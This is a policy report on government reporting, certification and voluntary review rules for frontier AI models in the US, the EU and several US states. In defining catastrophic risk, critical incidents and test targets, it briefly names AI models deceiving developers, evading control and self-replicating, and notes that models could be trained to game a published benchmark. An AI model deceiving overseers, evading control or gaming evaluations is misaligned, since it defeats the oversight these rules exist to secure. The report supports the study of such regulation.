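# Government reporting and certification requirements for large AI models

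## What reporting and certification requirements are

Reporting and certification requirements for AI models are legal duties on the companies that build the largest general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A reporting requirement obliges a developer to tell an agency or the public about a model, for instance that training is under way or what the safety tests found. A certification requirement goes further and calls for a formal finding by the developer, an outside auditor or an agency that the model or its maker meets a stated standard. The first such duties in the United States came from an executive order President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. The European Union, South Korea and China also have rules, and legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed laws. Congress has several bills before it but had enacted none as of early December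 2026.

Most of these rules reach only a handful of models, so it helps to begin with how a law picks them out.

### Which models count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) defines a "foundation model" as one with broad training data, general output and the ability to adapt to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York's law uses the same threshold, as did the 2023 executive order, which used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general model that could seriously threaten security or public health. The EU applies its heavier duties at a lower threshold, 10^25, and presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk".

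These thresholds measure training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference between this total and a chip's speed with an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. People easily confuse the two because the abbreviation "FLOPs" is used for both. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly describes the thresholds as operations per second. A threshold in operations per second would regulate computers rather than models, and the 2023 order did include a separate one for large computing clusters.

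For language models there is a rule of thumb, which appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments the model learns from). The factor of six is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work backwards and calculate how to adjust the parameter. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it overestimates compute unless P counts only the parameters in use.

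Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

That is just above the usual American line. Now cut the parameters to 100 billion and keep the same tokens:

6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

The smaller model falls well short of the definition in California and New York, but it exceeds the EU threshold, so its developer must meet the heavier set of EU duties.

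A developer can also count operations from its hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes Nvidia H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running at half that speed. On those assumptions, the larger model above would take about 67 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips for roughly three months. Very few companies can pay for that, and the requirements are partly meant to single out those few.

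Rules and proposals differ on which compute counts toward the total. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Commission's guidelines also count the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data, including samples it discards, but exclude safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. They allow an error margin of 30%, so a developer that reports 1.2 × 10^25 might have used as little as 0.84 × 10^25, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Close cases will therefore depend on how a company records its compute. Heim and Koessler favored counting only the initial large run, reasoning that fine-tuning then usually added about 1%.

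According to Heim and Koessler, the rules single out large general models because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and many capabilities can be used for good or harm. A model that is good at finding flaws in software, for example, can help to repair it or to break in. People also use and rely on the most capable models more, so a failure spreads further. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and because compute tracks cost, a compute threshold exempts small firms. California's legislators gave a similar reason in the findings that open SB 53. They wanted to follow the most advanced systems without burdening companies behind the frontier, though they conceded that smaller developers' models might one day need a law too. Heim and Koessler treat compute as a first filter, not a measure of danger, and researchers dispute whether it still works well as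 a filter.

Many laws also consider the company's size. California and New York define a "large frontier developer" as one with annual revenue above $500 million and impose heavier duties on it.

### Which harms count

The American laws address catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. Under SB 53, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

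A model that helped a gang steal $10 million would not meet the definition's threshold, and neither would a chatbot that harmed its users one at a time. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form. CSIS notes that the EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

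### The instruments, from registration to approval

This section lists the eight instruments that recur in these laws and proposals, roughly from least to most demanding. Most laws combine several of them.

Registration identifies developers to the state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), describes the requirement in New York's RAISE Act. A large frontier developer must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, giving its business names, its addresses and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns 5% or more. It must file again every two years or when ownership changes. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the company must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The form has no failing answers, but the office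 can fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing or for leaving false information uncorrected.

A notice of a training run concerns a particular model. The 2023 order required companies to tell the federal government about any current or planned work on a model above 10^26 operations. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, proposed a rule that would put those reports on a regular schedule. In the EU, developers notify the Commission. The notice brings the model under the duties for systemic risk, though here too there is no pass or fail. A developer may argue that its model should not be subject to those duties, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument.

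Reported test results give the government or the public some information about what a model can do. The tests usually include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous capabilities or flaws. Under the 2023 order, companies had to send the federal government their results and describe what they had done about them. In California, a large frontier developer publishes a summary in a transparency report when it releases a model. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. The California statute penalises false or misleading statements about the risk, but an alarming result does not in itself block a release. The European Commission has broader powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself, call for fixes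 or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests models under agreements with developers but cannot regulate them.

Developers must also report serious incidents after they happen. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours for the ordinary report. California defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the parameters, which let a thief run the model) counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts even without injury, but only if this happens outside a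 test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The office reviews each report and may pass it to other authorities, but SB 53 gives it no power to withdraw the model.

In a published safety framework, a developer tells the public how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. In California, the framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds that would cause concern, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. The company must comply with the framework it writes, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for the framework to meet, so a company that commits to little has few commitments it could violate.

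Independent auditors can be asked whether a company follows its own framework, or whether following it would reduce catastrophic risk enough. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, draws this distinction in an essay on the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. The bill assigned the first question to auditors of large developers. It reserved the second for the very largest developers, whose auditors would be independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the government for this work. Every six months, these organisations would send their assessment to the company and a Commerce Department official at the same time, so the company could not withhold bad news.

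An audit can lead to certification, a formal statement that the developer or the model meets the standard. The consequences of a refusal depend on the law. A refusal may only give an enforcement agency a reason to investigate, but if the law forbids release without a certificate, the certifier can in effect veto the release.

Licensing, or approval before release, gives that veto to an agency. The developer applies, the agency examines the evidence, and the model can be released only if the agency approves it. Under an emergency power to halt a model, which the FRONTIER Act also contained, the developer can release the model unless officials intervene. Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, pointed out that requiring a licence only for release might be too late, since someone could steal or leak the model first, and suggested development licences as a possible complement.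 Approval also depends on honest evidence, and *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for this kind of regulation, acknowledges that an applicant might submit fraudulent test data.

### The main positions

The dispute is largely about how far along this scale to go.

Supporters of disclosure would require only published frameworks, test summaries and incident reports, at least for now. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and using it to build the evidence for later rules, without freezing the technology. The reasoning is that nobody yet knows enough to write good safety standards into law.

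Supporters of audits also doubt fixed standards, but they do not want to rely on companies' self-reporting. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places independent verification between company self-assessment and direct government review.

The argument for requiring approval is that some mistakes would do too much harm if they were discovered only after release. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require permission before an advanced model is released, but private verifiers would do the evaluations, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Another new proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* argues that licensing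 is hard to put into practice because it needs a dedicated agency and agreed standards, which could take years to create, and that it may favour the companies best able to afford it. The same brief finds that many of these problems also affect registration, disclosure and auditing.

Others want minimal or voluntary duties, mainly because they fear slowing American companies down. The Trump administration has mostly taken this side. Its executive order of June 2026 invited developers to share models with federal evaluators and, according to a Hoover Institution analysis, ruled out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. On 29 September leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with the president, who had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A voluntary approach can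 still be demanding, however, and the White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

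## Mandatory reports to the US Commerce Department, 2023 to 2025

The Trump administration's voluntary approach replaced a compulsory one. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the largest AI developers to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security measures and safety tests. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collected one round of answers in 2024 and proposed making the reports quarterly, but President Donald Trump revoked the order before BIS issued a final rule. This remains the only compulsory federal reporting scheme for AI models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which any president can still use as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

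### What the order required

Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, dual-use foundation models. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. The definition covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards to block those uses.

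A company cannot check that last condition before it has trained the model, so the order set numerical thresholds that could be checked in advance and would apply until Commerce defined its own. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but it was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A separate threshold covered clusters of machines in a single data centre that were linked at more than 100 gigabits a second and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second.

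A cluster of that size needs about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, based on the peak speed the European Commission assumes for that chip. At half its peak speed, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. Owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power, so the government would have learned who was able to train a frontier model, including owners who had not announced plans to do so.

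Developers had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected both, and the results of red-team testing. The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce's standards agency, to write guidelines for this testing. Until the guidelines existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on four dangers: helping with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim provision did not require companies to run the tests.

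### The survey of January 2024

BIS sent the first compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel the reports, "especially AI safety test results". A Wired report, carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review as *OpenAI and other tech giants will have to warn US government*, described the plan as a way for the government to get advance warning of AI breakthroughs.

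By October 2024, companies had told the government about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they owned, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The announcement shows that the companies complied, but it did not name them or describe the results, so outsiders cannot use it to judge the quality of their answers.

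### The proposed quarterly rule

A survey gives a picture of one moment. On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a standing duty, which it published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Either of two activities would trigger it, whether already under way or planned within six months:

- a training run using more than 10^26 operations;
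- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster networked at more than 300 gigabits a second and capable, in theory, of more than 10^20 operations a second.

BIS narrowed the order's cluster test by tripling the network speed threshold, but widened it by dropping the requirement that all the machines sit in one data centre. It left biological models for a separate survey. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, so that a company could not halve its total by treating the pair as one. "Training" included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duty covered American companies and their foreign branches, anyone located in the United States, and universities as well as businesses.

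The notice itself was only an email identifying the activity. BIS would then send questions on four subjects:

1. current and planned training, including physical and digital protection against sophisticated attackers;
2. who owns and possesses the model weights, and how they protect them;
3. the results of red-team testing, and what the company has done in response;
4. anything else about the model's safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns.

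The fourth is broad already, and the proposal added that the questions "may not be limited to" these topics.

To illustrate the deadlines, suppose the rule had taken effect in time for a company planning a run above the threshold in August 2025, to finish in September. The dates of BIS's actions in this example are invented because the proposal gave the agency no deadline for sending its questions.

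| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The company sends its first notice, covering plans up to 15 October |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | The company's answers are due, 30 days later |
| 5 June | BIS tells the company that the answers are incomplete |
| 19 June | Corrected answers are due, 14 days later |
| 25 June | BIS asks for clarification |
| 2 July | The company's reply is due, 7 days later, unless it asks for more time |
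| 15 July | The company files its second quarterly notice, with the run still ahead |
| August to September | The run takes place |
| 15 October | The company files the notice for the quarter of the run |
| 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 | The company affirms "no applicable activities" seven times, once a quarter |

After the seventh affirmation, the company could stop filing until it had something new to report. A new plan at any point would restart the sequence.

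In this case BIS learns of the run almost four months before it begins. But a company that decided in May to start training in June would not have to give its first notice until 15 July, after training had begun.

The test results would arrive even later. A company that finishes training a model in September has no final results to report in the summer. Even if BIS sent questions on the day of the October notice, the company would have until 14 November to answer, and the proposal did not stop it from releasing the model in the meantime. Yet the administration had explained the policy in terms of safety before release. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser quoted in Mintz's *Biden's AI Executive Order Achieves First Major Milestones* (2024), said that regulators wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The quarterly schedule was much better suited to surveying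 the industry than to checking models before release.

BIS, which had surveyed the industry in January, estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It noted that the compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. It expected the number of companies to grow as the technology advanced, unless Commerce raised the thresholds.

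The BIS proposal estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks' work for one employee. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. Either figure is small compared with the cost of a training run that uses tens of thousands of chips, although the estimate depends on how many questions BIS chose to ask, which the proposal left open.

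BIS promised to treat everything it received as confidential under the Defense Production Act, so the public would not have seen the companies' answers. The Act forbids disclosure of information that a company asks the government to protect, unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defense. An official who willfully leaked such information, or a company that willfully refused to report, would have faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. California's later law takes nearly the opposite approach to both confidentiality and penalties.

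### Whether the Defense Production Act reached this far

An agency needs authority from Congress to demand reports, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress enacted early in the Korean War. The Act originally also let the government fix wages and prices, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953 (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). The Act still lets a president put government orders ahead of private ones, finance the production of critical goods and gather information from industry. Congress has since widened its definition of "national defense" to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

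Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this includes studies of whether American industry can support national defense. A competent authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must be assured that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

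BIS and its predecessors had used section 705 mainly for one-off studies. In the same month as the AI survey, for instance, the Commerce Department was starting a study of where American companies buy older types of computer chip. Charlie Bullock points out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Institute for Law & AI, 2024) that BIS had assessed the AI industry once before, in 1994. The 2024 reporting duty was new because it had no end date and would not contribute to a final study.

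BIS justified the new reporting requirement as a matter of industrial supply. It argued that makers of aircraft, surveillance equipment and security software already used AI and would soon need the most capable models to stay competitive. BIS said the government needed to know who was building such models so it could decide whether to encourage more development. The government also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military products and secure enough that an enemy could not disable them. BIS asked about biological weapons and self-replication because, it said, the government had to prepare industry for adversaries who used the models themselves.

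Critics thought this stretched a wartime production law into a general power to supervise AI. The law firm Morrison Foerster raised the question of presidential authority in *The AI Executive Order*, within weeks of the order. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued in its comment on the proposed rule that the Act was an emergency statute, unfit for use in ordinary times on matters with no direct link to defense production. Ashley Mehra made the most detailed case in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center. Mehra reviewed the Act's use, from Korean War minerals to pandemic ventilators, and found that presidents had lawfully used it to obtain tangible goods in a crisis, whereas demands for disclosure, Mehra argued, had no connection to producing, stockpiling or prioritising anything.

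The claim that the Act is only for emergencies is the weakest of these. Mehra's own brief quotes the Act's aim of meeting defense needs "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Section 705 also doesn't limit the president to a single survey. It covers "reports" and record-keeping, and it applies for as long as the Act is in force. Bullock therefore argues that critics could fairly call the rule bad policy but would struggle to show that it was illegal. He also cites uses of the Act far from arms production, such as securing natural gas for California during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. The Act's wording is a better argument than past practice, which shows what presidents got away with as much as what Congress meant.

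BIS has a harder time justifying the purpose of the reports. Section 705 allows the president to collect information needed to administer the Act, and the Act is about supply. Questions about who is training models, where the large clusters are and how well companies guard their weights fit that purpose fairly easily. Test results on whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen fit less well, because they concern protecting the country from the product. To cover them, BIS needed both the words "homeland security" in the definition and its argument that the results might reveal a need to invest in defenses. Statements like Buchanan's gave critics evidence that the real purpose was safety regulation.

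However, Mehra's brief overstates the mismatch. It says the reporting duties were meant to help label AI-generated content and prevent discrimination and job losses, but those were aims of the wider order. Section 4.2 mentions none of them, and the test subjects it names are weapons, software flaws, influence over events and self-replication.

Neither side said much about the two conditions in section 705, though the rule looks most open to challenge on them. It is hard to argue that BIS had defined the scope of an inquiry whose questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. And by the autumn of 2024 the AI Safety Institute, another part of Commerce, was testing new models before release under agreements with two leading developers. BIS could have replied that voluntary tests of two companies' models did not provide adequate data on the whole industry, but it would still have had to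 explain why it was also asking those two companies for safety results.

According to Bullock's summary of their comments, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, tighter definitions and secure handling of the data. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI. Bullock concluded that a lawsuit was unlikely, since the plaintiff would probably have to be one of the developers covered, but this does not settle whether the rule was lawful. BIS could have answered much of the statutory objection by adopting a closed list of questions tied to a stated purpose, as OpenAI's request suggested.

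The wording of the Defense Production Act gave fairly strong support for the January survey and the basic quarterly notices, but weaker support for the open-ended safety questions. Some objections did not depend on the Act's wording. Bullock recalls that President George H. W. Bush, on signing a renewal of the Act in 1992, complained that peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in American businesses. Another objection, that compulsory reports are compelled speech, rests on the Constitution and would apply even to a rule that Congress had plainly authorised.

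### Revocation, and the power that remains

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order rescinding a list of Biden's directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revoked order had directed BIS to collect the reports. BIS had not finalised its proposed rule by then, and the rule never took effect, though there seems to be no published notice formally withdrawing it. The legal dispute ended without a court ruling.

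The revocation removed the instruction to use section 705 on AI companies but did not change section 705. The proposal had also cited a 2012 order, still in force, that delegates the president's powers under the Act to Commerce and other departments. A later president could therefore restart the survey without a new law.

No administration appears to have tried. Trump's Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, instead told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. His June 2026 order relies on voluntary cooperation. BIS still runs its usual industrial surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried the announcement of one covering about 500 manufacturing entities, on the obstacles to wider use of 3D printing in defense production.

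The Act returned to AI policy news in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum, described in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). The dispute was over the military's use of Anthropic's models, not reporting. Both episodes fit Colin Grabow's complaint in *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention.

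How long the power lasts depends on Congress. Most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since kept it going with short extensions. The latest came with the stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026, which the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) describes as extending a broad range of programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), sets the Act's new expiry date at 11 December 2026. Section 705 allows the president to keep collecting information for two years after the Act ends. But section 705 is not among the exemptions from expiry listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, so a company that received a survey after a lapse would have grounds to contest it.

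A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and keep the power to demand information. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it would raise the maximum fine for refusing from $10,000 to $100,000 and forbid the president from using the power to obtain sensitive personal information. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

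## Voluntary review and outside auditors under the Trump administration

The Trump administration introduced two voluntary measures that needed no new statute, while Congress was extending the Defense Production Act a few months at a time. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, allows developers to submit their most capable models for government testing before release. On 29 September, six companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) to monitor their own models and hire outside auditors. Neither measure carries a penalty, but two leading developers reportedly restricted new models in June at the government's prompting, before officials had finished designing the review.

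### The June order

Trump rejected a draft of the order on 21 May, hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. The briefing calls the June version scaled back, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the two as nearly identical. Officials settled on a maximum review period of 30 days. They had earlier contemplated 90, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*.

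Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers new models. It gave three bodies 60 days to design a secret test and a procedure for using it. They were the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. These three led the work but had to consult the Commerce Department, which had run the 2024 survey.

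The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, but it can't check the model against a classified threshold, so it has to ask the government whether the model is covered. Because the benchmark measures only hacking ability, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would fall outside the order, although the 2023 order covered both risks.

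The procedure has three steps, all optional for the developer:

1. While a model is still in development, the company asks the government whether it meets the secret threshold.
2. If it does, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to share the model with other "trusted partners".
3. The company and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

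The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, and it doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does. For example, a company that wants banks and power companies to have a covered model on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September and release the model to the public at any later date. The public could therefore wait much longer than a month. Press accounts often confuse the two releases. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the 30 days as a window before public release.

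The delay is meant to let defenders use models that are good at finding software flaws before attackers can. For the same reason, another part of the order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, and tells the government to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the whole order as a measure for innovation and cybersecurity. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House also denied in a social media post that it was conducting oversight of AI models.

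The order's text mostly supports that description. It sets no standard a model must meet before release and gives officials no power to hold a model back after a worrying result.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, reviewed the framework in a closed meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, according to Yicai, so the framework may not have been complete. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White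 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

One term of the framework that became public is an exemption for open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Officials told the companies that the exemption applied for the time being. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had opposed early restrictions on open models, arguing that such models increase competition and help defenders.

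The exemption for open models is hard to reconcile with the order's purpose. A company that finds a dangerous capability in a closed model after release can cut off access or add safeguards, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A review before release would therefore matter more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. Open models have tended to be less capable than the best closed ones, which is the best argument for the exemption, but a capability threshold would already exclude weaker models without exempting the whole category.

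The case for secrecy is good for the framework's test questions but poor for its procedure. If the NSA published the questions, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments could learn which techniques worry the agency. The government could disclose who makes the decision, how long it takes and what officials may ask for after a bad result while keeping every test question classified.

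### Two models restricted in June

Yicai reported that in mid-June BIS, which proposed the 2024 reporting rule, sent Anthropic an export-control directive that forced it to take two of its top models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Yicai did not give the directive's legal grounds. Five Democratic senators later wrote to the White House to question the basis for the restrictions and ask what standards it used to evaluate models.

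The restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is better documented. OpenAI said on 26 June that it was delaying the full public launch at the government's request and would begin with a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities (The News International, *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting*, 2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (*Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, 2026).

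The two descriptions imply different powers. If OpenAI merely told the government who its partners were, it kept control of the release. If officials approved each customer, they could veto any sale, which is more intrusive than a single decision on the model. The June order's wording, that companies and government "collaborate" to select partners, could describe either arrangement. Washenko (2026) took the second view in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, which had the summary line "So much for voluntary review."

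Both cases came after the order but more than a month before the White House declared the framework complete, so they are evidence of how officials behaved without a finished procedure. The framework may since have made their requests more predictable, or made them routine, but outsiders cannot tell which because it is secret. The government does not appear to have published a decision clearing or refusing any model.

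### Whether "voluntary" is the right word

The order bars any reading of section 3 that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. That limit applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export control. The government can therefore run a voluntary review and still use those powers to restrict a company's model if the company declines to take part.

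*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order voluntary in form but stressed how much it set up, including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-managed review before release. Mondaq expected participation to be close to "de facto mandatory", because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract national security scrutiny. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the administration was running a "soft compliance" system. In Ji's view, a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

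Hashim and colleagues make the strongest claim, that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This is a fair description of what happened in June, at least if Altman's remark was accurate. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it would have done so within weeks of the directive to its main rival.

The term "licensing" describes the whole arrangement less well. Licensing covers every model above a set threshold, whereas the framework leaves out open models and any danger unrelated to hacking. Companies also had their own reasons to release models in stages. Anthropic was already limiting an earlier Mythos model to selected partners, and it added another 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order, Fortune (2026) reported. Companies may have done some of what looks like compliance anyway.

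Review is voluntary under the order's text, but not in practice for a company whose model has alarmed the government. A better test of whether it is voluntary would be a case in which a company refused and officials accepted the refusal, but no such case seems to be public. Formalising the practice could also restrain the government, because officials who issue licences under a statute usually have to apply published criteria and give reasons that a court can review. No such requirements applied in June.

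### The Accord and its auditors

The Accord concerns how companies govern themselves. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft attended the August meeting but is not a signatory.

The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: technical safety controls, internal monitoring, external audits and supervision by the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The agreement creates no legal duties for now. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that it did not rule out later legislation, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

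The Super Intelligence Force, a task force, runs the Accord for the government. It had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairs include Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the first deadlines with them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines, based on the White House's statement.

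| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

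Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for an auditor to check. This may make sense, because an auditor hired early can say whether a draft standard is specific enough to audit. The standards are internal, so the audits will probably check only whether a company follows its own rules.

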